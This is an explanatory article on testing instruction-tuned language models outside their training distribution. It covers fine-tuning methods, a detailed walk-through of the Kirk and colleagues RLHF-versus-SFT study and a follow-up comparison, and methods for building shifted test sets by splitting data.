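# Testing instruction-tuned language models outside their training distribution

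## What an out-of-distribution test of an instruction-tuned model measures

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test of a language model measures how well the model handles prompts that differ from its training prompts in some way the tester can name, whether in topic, style, kind of task, or who is asking. The more common test takes its prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so a high score shows only that the model handles prompts like those it was trained on. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that almost all earlier work on models trained on human preferences had tested them only within the training distribution.

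One exception is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then had the same models summarise news articles. Kirk and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a different pretrained model and compared the training methods one by one.

### From raw text to a model that carries out requests

Developers first pretrain such a model by training a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes that text as most of the web, plus code repositories and digitised books. Kirk and colleagues started from Meta's LLaMA model. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that 67% of its training mixture came from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, and 15% from C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages.

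A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model may follow with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if continuing a list of questions. Instruction tuning is the further training that makes the model carry out requests written in ordinary language. Developers have several methods for it, which use different data.

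Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with example answers. The model learns to reproduce the answers token by token, using the same objective as in pretraining, but developers usually exclude the prompt from the loss so that the model doesn't learn to imitate users. In the Reddit case, an example answer is the short summary that a poster attached to their own post.

Picking the better of two summaries is often easier than writing a good one, and a reward model makes use of this. The trainer shows people pairs of answers to the same prompt, records which they prefer, and fits a model that gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. In Stiennon and colleagues' version the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

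$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers either one; a lead of one point means about 73%.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximises is usually not the bare score but

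$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{RL}}(y|x)$ is the probability of the answer under the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)$ is its probability under the SFT model that training started from, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for drifting away from the SFT model (Kirk and colleagues used 0.05). Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty partly to keep the answers similar to those their reward model was trained on, so the training method itself is partly designed to limit distribution shift.

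Once a reward model exists, RLHF needs only prompts. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but doesn't train on that dataset's answers or preference labels, because a ready-made reward model does all the scoring. Best-of-N uses the reward model without further training. It samples N answers from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest score. Kirk and colleagues set N to 16. Another common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

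Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparison with a known solution to a mathematics problem. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that RLVR was chosen over RLHF because every training prompt had a programmatic check of correctness, so there was no need for a learned reward whose noise might obscure the signal. There is no such check for the quality of a summary, and the Reddit experiments do not use RLVR.

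The sizes below come from Lambert's account of two well-documented recipes, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 (2024). The Reddit data from Stiennon and colleagues is included alongside them.

| Method | Data it consumes | Size in a documented recipe | In the Reddit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Prompts with example answers | About 10,000 (InstructGPT); about 1 million (Tülu 3) | 123,169 posts with their authors' summaries, about 5% of them held back |
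| Reward model | Prompts with answers that people or machines have compared | 33,000 prompts (InstructGPT) | 64,832 comparisons of summaries |
| RLHF | Prompts, plus a finished reward model | 31,000 prompts (InstructGPT) | Reddit posts |
| Best-of-N | No training data of its own, but a finished reward model | None | None |
| RLVR | Prompts with an automatic check | About 10,000 prompts (Tülu 3) | Not used |

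Training recipes have since grown longer. DeepSeek R1's training alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning, and training for several 2026 models ends with a stage in which specialised "teacher" models train one final model on that model's own answers. Recent models have often been trained on more datasets than the table has rows.

### Training distribution and test distribution

Let $P$ be the distribution that the training data come from, meaning how likely each prompt is to appear together with each answer, and let $Q$ be the corresponding distribution for the test data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a distribution shift as $P \neq Q$. If $P = Q$, the problem is ordinary learning from samples.

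A random split makes $Q$ equal to $P$. Stiennon and colleagues held back about 6,000 of their Reddit posts. If they chose those posts at random, the posts differ from the training posts only by chance and form an in-distribution (ID) test set. The news articles form an OOD test set.

What exactly has shifted is a further question, and here it helps to split the distribution in two:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y|x)$$

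$P(x)$ describes which prompts a model receives, and $P(y|x)$ describes which answers count as good for a given prompt. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers, classifies shifts by which of these changes. A change in only the prompts is called covariate shift, and is by far the most studied case. A change in only the right answers is label shift. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. In a full shift, both change.

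Moving from Reddit to news changes what counts as a good summary as well as the input text, so it is not purely a covariate shift, even though the request is still "summarise this". Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit posts whose summaries ran to between 24 and 48 tokens, and models trained on news summaries write about twice as much. Raters also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary, whereas plain copying did badly on Reddit posts. A Reddit-trained model may therefore score lower on news because it misinterprets the articles or because it learned to write short summaries that suited Reddit, and a single score can't show which.

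With an instruction-tuned model, the tester can sometimes fix this in the prompt. The same review points out that naming the task or domain in the input turns a label shift into a covariate shift. For example, a prompt that asks for a summary of about 80 tokens states the new standard, so only the inputs change. Other changes are harder to remove this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists the task rule, the prompt style, the interface to external tools and the safety policy among the things that can still change after broad pretraining. Under a new safety policy, an answer that was right in training can be wrong in the test even when the question is identical.

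The size of the loss from $P$ to $Q$ is the generalisation gap:

$$G = S_P - S_Q$$

where $S_P$ is the model's average score on the ID test set and $S_Q$ its average score on the OOD test set, both on the same scale. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) offers a clean pair of numbers, from classifiers, where the score is plain accuracy. The experimenters adapted the same pretrained models in two ways. Linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new final layer, gave 83% ID and 66% OOD, a gap of 17 points. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, gave 85% and 59%, a gap of 26. Someone with only an ID test set would have chosen full fine-tuning. (A small gap is no merit by itself, though: a model that scores 30% on both sets has a gap of zero.)

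### Out of distribution relative to which data?

An instruction-tuned model has several training distributions, not the single $P$ assumed so far: the pretraining text, the example answers, the preference data, and the prompts for reinforcement learning. "Out of distribution" has no definite meaning until the tester specifies which one is meant. Some researchers choose one by convention. *LEVI* (2024), for example, distinguishes the pretraining, fine-tuning and test distributions, and uses "in-distribution" only for the fine-tuning data.

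In the Reddit example, the news articles are new relative to the example summaries, the human comparisons and the reinforcement-learning prompts, which all came from Reddit, but not relative to pretraining. LLaMA's pretraining data was 82% general web text, so the model had almost certainly processed a great deal of news before anyone trained it on Reddit summaries. (Whether it had processed these particular articles is the separate problem of contamination.) The test therefore measures whether a skill acquired in instruction tuning carries over to a kind of text already covered in pretraining. This is useful to know, but it is narrower than whether the model can handle unfamiliar kinds of text. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

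The datasets used after pretraining can also differ from one another. If a developer adds news articles to the RLHF prompts but keeps a reward model trained only on Reddit comparisons, news is in-distribution for the reinforcement learning but out-of-distribution for the reward model that provides its training signal. *Rufus-Air* took its prompts from one public dataset and its reward model from another project with its own training data, so a test prompt could easily be in-distribution for one but not the other.

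Pretraining data is the hardest reference point for an out-of-distribution test. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) deals with this difficulty by training a small model from scratch, character by character, on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4 and presumably free of typing errors. The experimenters then put typos into a chosen share of the words in the test stories, and could be fairly confident that the model had never seen a typo in training. However, this approach required using a toy model.

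Testers often can't inspect the training data of a model of ordinary size. *From Tokens To Agents* stresses that open weights do not mean open data, and counts LLaMA 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek R1 among the open-weight models. The 2022 review uses the term "assumed shift" for studies that claim to test generalisation without establishing how the test data relate to the training data, and it found that their share had risen over the years before it appeared. A tester who fine-tunes an open-weight model can still say whether a test set is OOD relative to the fine-tuning data. If the developer has kept the fine-tuning data private as well, the tester can only guess whether the test set is OOD relative to those data.

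### Three claims that need different comparisons

Kirk and colleagues observed that instruction-tuned models seem to do well across a wide range of settings, and that nobody knew whether this was due to the training methods, the size of the models or the breadth of the data. A score on news articles can't settle this alone. The conclusions it can support depend on what the tester compares it with.

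To support a claim that one training method generalises better than another, say RLHF over SFT, the tester fixes the pretrained model and the data and varies only the method, as in the comparison of linear probing with full fine-tuning. This is hard to do for RLHF and SFT because they don't use the same data. Stiennon and colleagues trained their RLHF models using tens of thousands of human comparisons on top of the example summaries, and they acknowledged that cost had kept them from collecting an equivalent amount of high-quality example answers for the SFT baseline. Their RLHF models did do better on news, but this may be due to the method or to the extra human labour. Best-of-N helps a little to separate the two, which is why Kirk and colleagues included it. It uses the same reward model as RLHF but no reinforcement learning, so access to preference data can't explain a difference between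 them.

To test a claim about a dataset, researchers keep the pretrained model, the method and the number of examples fixed and change the data. For example, they might train one model on 100,000 Reddit posts and another on 50,000 Reddit posts and 50,000 e-mails, each paired with a summary, then test both on summarizing news articles. The datasets need to be the same size because a larger one could lead to a better score through size alone. Both also need to exclude news. If half of the second dataset were news, a better score on news would show only that training on news helps with news.

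Testing the claim that a particular model will hold up in use doesn't require a second training run. It requires test prompts that resemble what users will send, and either a pass mark fixed beforehand or a score for the system the model would replace. The model's history hardly matters here, and familiarity with the test material from pretraining can be an advantage. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) makes a similar distinction for pretrained weights in general. It argues that anyone who wants the best test performance should use the strongest weights available, while anyone who wants a fair measure of generalisation from training data to test data should look for weights that leak less information about the test. A newspaper that wants a summariser is better off with a model that saw a lot of news in pretraining, but when a researcher compares RLHF with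 SFT, the same background may raise both models' scores and hide the difference between them.

How far $Q$ should be from $P$ also depends on the claim. If a developer claims only that a model summarises Reddit posts, a poor score on news does not count against the claim. A claim that the model summarises English prose does cover news, but it also covers court judgments and meeting minutes, and a good score on news is weak evidence of how well the model summarises those.

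For a model in use, $Q$ also changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a loop in which a model's outputs influence its users, the users adapt their prompts, and further fine-tuning changes the model. The book concludes that testing robustness in this setting is closer to monitoring a changing system than to certifying a fixed one. The newspaper would have to sample new articles periodically and score its summariser again.

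## One evaluation from start to finish: comparing three ways of fine-tuning

To find out which stage of instruction tuning helps a model with unfamiliar prompts, Kirk and colleagues compared SFT, best-of-16 and RLHF on summarising text and following general instructions. For each task, they chose an ID test set and at least one OOD test set, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. They published the study in 2023 and presented it at ICLR in 2024.

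The scores are a poor guide to current systems. LLaMA dates from 2023 and OPT, another family of pretrained models from Meta, from 2022, and the largest model in the study has 7 billion parameters. The design is still a good example of how to run such a test, and its weaknesses are instructive too.

### Where the models came from

For the summarising task, Kirk and colleagues trained all the models themselves, starting from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They used Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit posts, summaries and roughly 64,000 human comparisons, though their appendix lists 92,858 comparisons for the training part alone and they don't explain the difference. They trained the SFT and RLHF models on the same posts, but used the attached summaries only for SFT. To save computing power, they froze the first 80% of the layers in every model.

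They tried three to five learning rates for each type of model and kept the one that did best on held-out Reddit data. They didn't use news articles for this choice, because developers usually have no examples of the unfamiliar prompts their model will later receive. Choosing the learning rate by the news score would also have made that score overstate how well the models handle unfamiliar prompts.

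For the instruction task they took ready-made models. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, had built a framework for cheap experiments with human feedback and released the models they trained in it, also from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Their starting point was Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 instructions with answers written by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. They divided most of it into separate parts:

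- 10,000 instructions with answers, for SFT
- another 10,000 instructions, for collecting preferences between pairs of the SFT model's answers
- another 20,000 instructions without answers, for reinforcement learning
- 2,000 for validation

The SFT and RLHF models trained on the same posts in the summarising task, but on different instructions in the other task. Any difference between their results in that second task could therefore come partly from the training data rather than the fine-tuning method.

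### Choosing the test sets

The ID test set for summaries was the held-back part of the Reddit data, and the OOD test set was CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with summaries.

The instruction task needed a new ID test set because Dubois and colleagues might have used leftover Alpaca data when training and selecting their models. Kirk and colleagues therefore generated new instructions with the procedure that had produced the training set. This procedure, a variant of Self-Instruct, prompts a language model with a few seed instructions to write similar ones.

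They used AlpacaEval as the milder shift. Dubois and colleagues built this set of 805 instructions from five public test sets, choosing the mixture to resemble what people had typed into a public demonstration of an Alpaca model. The largest share, 252, came from the original Self-Instruct test set, and the rest came from collections of chatbot requests. One item asks for help with nicer handwriting, and another asks what would have happened if Turing hadn't cracked the Enigma code.

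The harder shift was a new set called Sequential Instructions. Kirk and colleagues made it using the Self-Instruct procedure with different seed instructions and a different prompt. They prompted text-davinci-003 for 20 varied tasks at a time. Some of the conditions in the prompt were routine, such as that the tasks be in English and not require pictures or sound. The key requirement was that each instruction be sequential or compositional, "containing multiple steps, where each step is related to the previous steps". One of the resulting instructions is to summarize the history of the Cold War, explain its outcome and discuss its significance today.

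Some items meet the requirement more strictly than others. One asks the model to sort five emotions into two categories and explain each choice, so a mistake in the sorting spoils the explanation. The Cold War item meets it less strictly, because a model could write its three parts in almost any order.

GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt, and a model's score is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred its answer. A check against human raters supported using GPT-4 to judge summaries. People wrote the reference summaries, but text-davinci-003 wrote the reference answers to the instructions. That model also wrote the answers that the SFT model was trained to reproduce, so an SFT model that imitated it perfectly would win about half the time. As a second measure, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two models' answers directly.

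### Results on summaries

Best-of-16 came first, RLHF second and SFT third on both Reddit posts and news articles. All three did worse on news, by about the same amount. Best-of-16 and RLHF are therefore better choices than SFT for summarising news, but neither generalises better when measured by the gap between Reddit and news performance.

SFT and best-of-16 had the same gap, which Kirk and colleagues explained by testing the reward model on its own. It picked the summary that people preferred in 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs, a drop of 4.2 points. But people also agree with one another less often on news summaries (about 66% of the time) than on Reddit summaries (about 70%). Most of the drop may therefore come from less consistent labels, and the reward model may judge news summaries about as well as Reddit ones.

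An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for best-of-16. Suppose the SFT model beats the reference on 40% of Reddit posts and 25% of news articles, and that picking the best of 16 samples adds 15 points on both. Best-of-16 then scores 55% on Reddit and 40% on news, so both methods do 15 points worse on news. If the reward model were worse at judging news, picking the best sample might add only 8 points there. Best-of-16 would then score 33% on news, and its gap would grow to 22 points, with 15 coming from the SFT model and 7 from the reward model.

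The equal gaps are consistent with the reward model generalising well. Kirk and colleagues concluded that the whole drop for best-of-16 came from the SFT model that wrote the samples. They recommend best-of-N where the reward model is likely to generalise well, but note that the method can't return an answer the underlying model never writes and that each answer takes 16 times as much compute to produce. However, the 71.6% comes from pairs of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected years earlier. Ranking 16 samples from a single LLaMA model may be harder, since they are likely to resemble one another more.

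### Results on instructions

Here RLHF beat best-of-16 on all three test sets, and both beat SFT. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why the order of the top two had reversed, but pointed out that the tasks are very different and the training procedures are not identical. RLHF's lead over SFT on AlpacaEval was expected, because Dubois and colleagues had reported that PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for RLHF in both studies, raised their model's win rate against text-davinci-003 from 44% to 55%.

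The generalisation gaps depended on the test set. All three methods lost about the same amount of performance from the ID test to AlpacaEval, but RLHF had a much smaller gap than SFT on Sequential Instructions.

In head-to-head comparisons, both RLHF and best-of-16 beat SFT more often on AlpacaEval than on the ID test, by about 3.5 percentage points. Kirk and colleagues took this as a sign that the two methods generalise better than SFT even under the milder shift, though sampling error could account for a change that small. This result differs slightly from the one based on comparisons with the reference answers. The two measures can disagree because a head-to-head comparison detects a difference between two answers even when both beat the reference or both lose to it.

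The paper's abstract concludes that RLHF generalises better than SFT, particularly as the distribution shift grows. Its discussion section is more careful, calling the results mixed for measures that control for ID performance, and is the better summary. The claim about larger shifts rests on one test set, Sequential Instructions, and RLHF had no such advantage in the move from Reddit to news, which the paper describes as difficult. The Sequential Instructions result may also have more to do with length than generalisation. RLHF models tend to write longer answers, as Kirk and colleagues mention in another context, and a prompt with three parts calls for a longer answer than a prompt with one.

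RLHF improved scores but also made the summaries less varied. The experimenters sampled 16 summaries of the same post and measured how many distinct word sequences they contained, on a scale where higher means more varied. The largest OPT model scored 0.79 after SFT and 0.07 after RLHF. A heavier penalty for drifting from the SFT model reduced variety further, although one might expect it to restore some, and generally lowered performance. The low variety after RLHF is also a reason to run best-of-N on an SFT model, because choosing among 16 nearly identical summaries gains little.

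### Changing one property at a time

The move from Reddit to news changes several things at once. In a second series of experiments, Kirk and colleagues divided the Reddit data itself in three ways, each time training on one part and using the other as the OOD test:

- By length, with training posts shorter than 245 words, the median.
- By sentiment, with training posts that an automatic classifier rated below the median, meaning more negative.
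- By subreddit, with training posts only from r/relationships, a forum that supplies more than half of the data.

They divided the human comparisons the same way. Otherwise the reward model would have trained on long posts while the SFT model trained only on short ones, and RLHF would have had indirect access to the test distribution. Each division left around 60,000 posts for training and a little over 3,000 for the OOD test.

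For these experiments they used OPT in five sizes, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and best-of-64 instead of best-of-16. A separate reward model, trained on the whole undivided dataset, took GPT-4's place as the judge. (The main text says that it was built on LLaMA, the appendix that it was built on OPT.)

Only the division by length opened a clear gap for SFT. A model trained on relationship posts summarised posts from other forums about as well as relationship posts, and the division by sentiment made almost no difference either. Both test sets differ from the training data by construction, but the difference hardly matters for summarising. A developer who reported only the sentiment result could truthfully claim that the model generalises well out of distribution, but the claim would be uninformative.

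At the largest size, the ranking matched the LLaMA result, with best-of-N first, then RLHF, then SFT. In a side experiment, reward models with 125 million and 350 million parameters picked the preferred summary 48.2% and 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. Best-of-N improved on SFT only above 350 million parameters, which makes sense, since using a reward model that performs at chance amounts to picking a sample at random.

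The choice of judge is a weakness here. Kirk and colleagues argued that the judge was independent because it had a different random seed and different training data. But that data included the comparisons used to train the reward models for RLHF and best-of-N, so the judge probably shares some of their mistakes. An answer that exploits a shared mistake would get a high score from both the reward model and the judge. SFT can't benefit in this way because it doesn't use a reward model.

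### Does this separate the dataset from the method?

Kirk and colleagues claim that running OOD tests after every stage of the pipeline lets them "disentangle" the dataset's contribution to generalisation from the training method's. The claim is partly true for the method but hard to defend for the dataset.

Testing a claim about the effect of a training dataset requires training on different datasets, but the LLaMA experiments use only one for each task. Changing the test set shows how a trained model performs on other data, but not how it would have performed with different training. The OPT experiments use three training sets, but each has its own OOD test set, so a larger gap for length than for sentiment could be due to the training posts or to the test posts.

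For the method, the comparison controls some things well. All the models start from the same pretrained LLaMA, and in the summarising task they train on the same posts. But RLHF also gets the human comparisons, so its lead over SFT has the same two possible causes as in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, the method and the extra data. The instruction task is less even:

| | SFT | Best-of-16 | RLHF |
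|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with example answers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Further instructions with human preferences | None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Further instructions without answers | None | None | 20,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | No | No | Yes |

The extra instructions come from the same source as the others, so they don't make RLHF's training data more similar to AlpacaEval or Sequential Instructions. But RLHF used 40,000 instructions, compared with 10,000 for SFT, and the comparison doesn't include an SFT model trained on 40,000.

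On summaries, best-of-16, which uses RLHF's reward model to choose among 16 samples, did better than RLHF on both test sets. The improvement over SFT therefore doesn't require reinforcement learning.

The answer is less clear for instructions. RLHF beat best-of-16 although both used the same reward model, so access to preferences can't explain the difference. The cause could be reinforcement learning itself, the 20,000 additional instructions, or the number of samples, since 16 is modest and Dubois and colleagues used 1,024 by default. A larger N gives the reward model more influence over the final answer, and there is no obvious N that makes best-of-N use the reward model as much as RLHF does.

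Best-of-16 also can't show whether SFT would generalise as well as RLHF if it had the same preference information. Testing that requires a model trained with the SFT objective on data that reflect the preferences. AlpacaFarm includes two such methods. One continues SFT on the preferred answer from each pair. The other, called expert iteration, runs best-of-N on new instructions and then fine-tunes the model on the winning answers. AlpacaFarm reports that PPO did better than the other training methods it tested, but it used only one set of test instructions and so could not measure a generalisation gap. Kirk and colleagues had ID and OOD test sets but did not include either method.

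### A second team reuses the test sets

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison on the same instruction test sets. The paper circulated in 2025 before appearing at the student workshop of EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

They started again from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and applied SFT with 9,686 AlpacaFarm examples. From that model they trained four others, each with a different method: PPO (as in Kirk and colleagues' RLHF), DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, and ORPO adds to the usual SFT objective a term that favours preferred answers. For best-of-16, they sampled answers from the SFT model.

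The preference data for these methods combined ordinary instructions with 10,796 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers to harmful requests. The held-back part of that dataset was the ID safety test. The OOD safety tests were 700 prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 from DataAdvisor, two other collections of harmful requests.

A larger and newer model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, rated each answer separately on several criteria. Its factuality ratings, which cover correctness and completeness, matched those of human raters 77.6% of the time. The first three columns of numbers below give the percentage of answers that were at least as factual as the reference. The last three give the percentage of harmful requests that the fine-tuned model answered, so lower is better. All six columns are for answers sampled at temperature 1.0, the more random of the two settings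 tested.

| Method | Factual: ID test | Factual: AlpacaEval | Factual: Sequential Instructions | Harmful: PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmful: BeaverTails | Harmful: DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.0 | 60.5 | 75.8 | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 75.6 | 62.6 | 82.9 | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 |
| PPO | 77.6 | 58.9 | 75.4 | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| DPO | 76.5 | 66.2 | 85.0 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| KTO | 79.7 | 66.9 | 85.8 | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
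| ORPO | 77.6 | 62.1 | 81.1 | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |

The largest differences are in safety, but the SFT model never saw any safety data. PKU-SafeRLHF is in-distribution for the other methods and out-of-distribution for SFT, so the 91.3% on DataAdvisor reflects the lack of safety training rather than a failure of SFT. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unusual and say that it isolates the effect of adding safety preferences.

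In best-of-16, the reward model was trained on safety data, but the SFT model that wrote the answers was not. If the SFT model had a 91.3% chance of answering any DataAdvisor request on each try, all 16 samples would be harmful for about 23% of requests (0.913 to the power of 16), and a perfect reward model would bring the harmful response rate down to that level. The actual rate was 73.9%. Either the SFT model almost never refuses most of these requests, so there is often no safe sample to choose, or the reward model often fails to choose a safe sample when there is one.

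Comparing PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO is fairer because all four had safety preferences from the same dataset. On the ID test they answered between 1.5% and 8.5% of harmful requests, and a developer might have considered them all acceptable. On DataAdvisor they answered between 2.0% and 45.8%. This is better evidence that the training method affects generalisation than the comparison of RLHF with SFT, but it doesn't establish which method is best. When Janiak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Qwen2, a newer pretrained model, DPO answered 42.1% of the DataAdvisor requests and KTO only 15.8%, the reverse of their order on LLaMA. They did not report PPO for Qwen2.

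The two studies partly agree on factuality. Every method scored 10 to 19 points lower on AlpacaEval than on the ID test. DPO, KTO and best-of-16 scored 7 to 10 points higher than SFT on Sequential Instructions, which fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that methods with access to preferences do better there. PPO doesn't fit that finding, because it scored about the same as SFT on Sequential Instructions. It also scored slightly lower than SFT on AlpacaEval, where it had the largest drop from the ID test, 18.8 points compared with 13.5 for SFT. Janiak and colleagues nevertheless write that SFT had the weakest factual generalisation and that this is consistent with the earlier study.

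Their own appendix complicates this further with a second set of PPO results, apparently for the less random setting. There, PPO scores 65.7% on AlpacaEval and 84.2% on Sequential Instructions, well above SFT at 62.0% and 75.8%. The answers were also much less concise. Janiak and colleagues remark that the PPO model released by Dubois and colleagues is long-winded and theirs isn't, so the two sets of results may describe two different models. If so, the PPO model that Kirk and colleagues tested leads SFT on Sequential Instructions, but a retrained one doesn't.

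The Reddit posts that Kirk and colleagues used for training are an additional OOD test here, since none of these models had trained on them. The resulting factuality gaps are hard to interpret because they are differences between scores on two different scales. A small classifier that detects unsupported claims scored the summaries of the posts, while the Llama judge scored the ID answers.

Janiak and colleagues also measured how similar each test set was to the SFT training prompts. They converted the prompts into vectors that represent their meaning, averaged the vectors for each set, and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is higher for sets with more similar content. AlpacaEval scored 0.079, the ID test set 0.134, and Sequential Instructions 0.150, so Sequential Instructions was slightly closer to the training prompts than the ID test set was. Janiak and colleagues describe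 Sequential Instructions as a shift in difficulty, which this measure can't detect. In Kirk and colleagues' main result, RLHF's advantage over SFT on Sequential Instructions may therefore have less to do with distance from the training data than with how much the model has to do for each prompt.

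## Building a shifted test set from existing data

To test how a model handles a particular change, a tester can look for suitable prompts in existing datasets or write new ones. Existing prompts cost less, and people wrote many of them for their own purposes. But it is hard to find prompts that differ from the training set in the way being tested and in few other ways.

### From the claim to a label in the data

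Suppose a software firm fine-tunes a model on customers' questions, each paired with the support team's answer, and claims that the model can handle new questions. If "new" means questions that arrive next year, the label to use is the date. If it means questions about an unreleased product, the label is the product. If it means questions that raise several problems at once, the firm's records probably contain no label for that, and the number of words in each question has to serve as a rough substitute.

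*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* proposes the GenBench taxonomy, which helps with this choice. One of the taxonomy's five axes is the type of generalisation being tested. Moving to a new product or a later date changes the domain, a loose term for texts that share a topic or style. Other tests cover new tasks, new languages, new grammatical forms, or new combinations of familiar parts. Robustness tests check whether a model relies on accidental patterns in its training data. A test in a new language provides little evidence for a firm's claim about new products.

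Another axis is the source of the shift, which determines how much the tester controls. With two datasets that different people collected, the tester controls neither the data nor the difference between them. With a single dataset, the tester can choose where to divide it. The review describes the division as a rule $f$ applied to a property $\tau$ of each item. In the notation used earlier for the training and test distributions,

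$$P(x,y) = B(x,y \mid f_{\text{train}}(\tau) = \text{true}), \qquad Q(x,y) = B(x,y \mid f_{\text{test}}(\tau) = \text{true})$$

where $B$ is the distribution of the whole collection. When Kirk and colleagues divided Reddit posts by length, $\tau$ was the number of words, $f_{\text{train}}$ was true below the median and $f_{\text{test}}$ was true for the rest. The tester therefore has two decisions to make, which property to use and where to draw the line, and the second can matter as much as the first.

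### Cutting one dataset by an attribute

To split a dataset by a property, the tester computes that property for every item, chooses a cutoff, trains the model on the items on one side and tests it on those on the other. A random sample held back from the training side serves as the in-distribution (ID) test set. Because all the items come from one collection, with one format and one set of labelling instructions, a difference in score between the two test sets is unlikely to come from a change of annotators.

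For a numeric property such as length, the tester can split the data at the median, train on one half and test on the other. For named groups, such as products or forums, the tester can hold out one group for testing, but the result may depend on which group is chosen, so it is worth repeating the test with several. The tester can also split by date, training on earlier data and testing on later data, as happens when a firm deploys a model. However, if the model's pretraining data run past the split date, it may already have processed text from the test period. Records of chatbot use such as WildChat also allow splits by user or place.

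Where no label captures the difference, the tester can convert the texts into vectors, as Janiak and colleagues did, and hold out a cluster of neighbouring ones. This also keeps most near-copies of a text together, either in the held-out set or outside it. However, a cluster comes with no description of what its texts have in common, so a low score on it shows that the model has a weakness but not which claim the developer should withdraw.

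Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, examined how well such splits predict performance on new data. They split the data for each of seven language tasks at random, by length (with roughly the longest 10% of sentences as the test set), and by cluster. For the cluster splits, they picked a random item, used its nearest neighbours as the test set, and repeated this several times. They then scored the models on new samples that users would expect them to handle, such as articles from another news source or headlines from a later year.

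For most tasks they reported the share of a simple baseline's errors that the model removed:

$$r = \frac{p_s - p_b}{1 - p_b}$$

Here $p_s$ is the model's score and $p_b$ is the baseline's. A model with 90% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50% has $r = 0.8$. In the table, higher values are better except in the last row.

| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Held-out cluster | New sample |
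|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word classification | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Rating translations (size of error) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

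Random splits overestimated performance on new samples in all seven tasks, the length cut in five and the cluster cut in four. The mean squared distance from the new-sample result was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length and 0.011 for clusters, though the swapped-words task alone accounts for more than half of the random-split figure. Søgaard and colleagues recommend using several independent test sets where possible and biased cuts otherwise.

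A random split can also rank two models in the wrong order. Removing the layer that chooses a sentence's tags jointly lowered the part-of-speech tagger's score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952. On the new sample, the tagger did slightly better without the layer, scoring 0.930 instead of 0.927.

For emojis and news, the test on the longest sentences was easier than the random one, presumably because a longer text gives a classifier more information. A tester who assumed that unfamiliar data must be harder would have misread those results.

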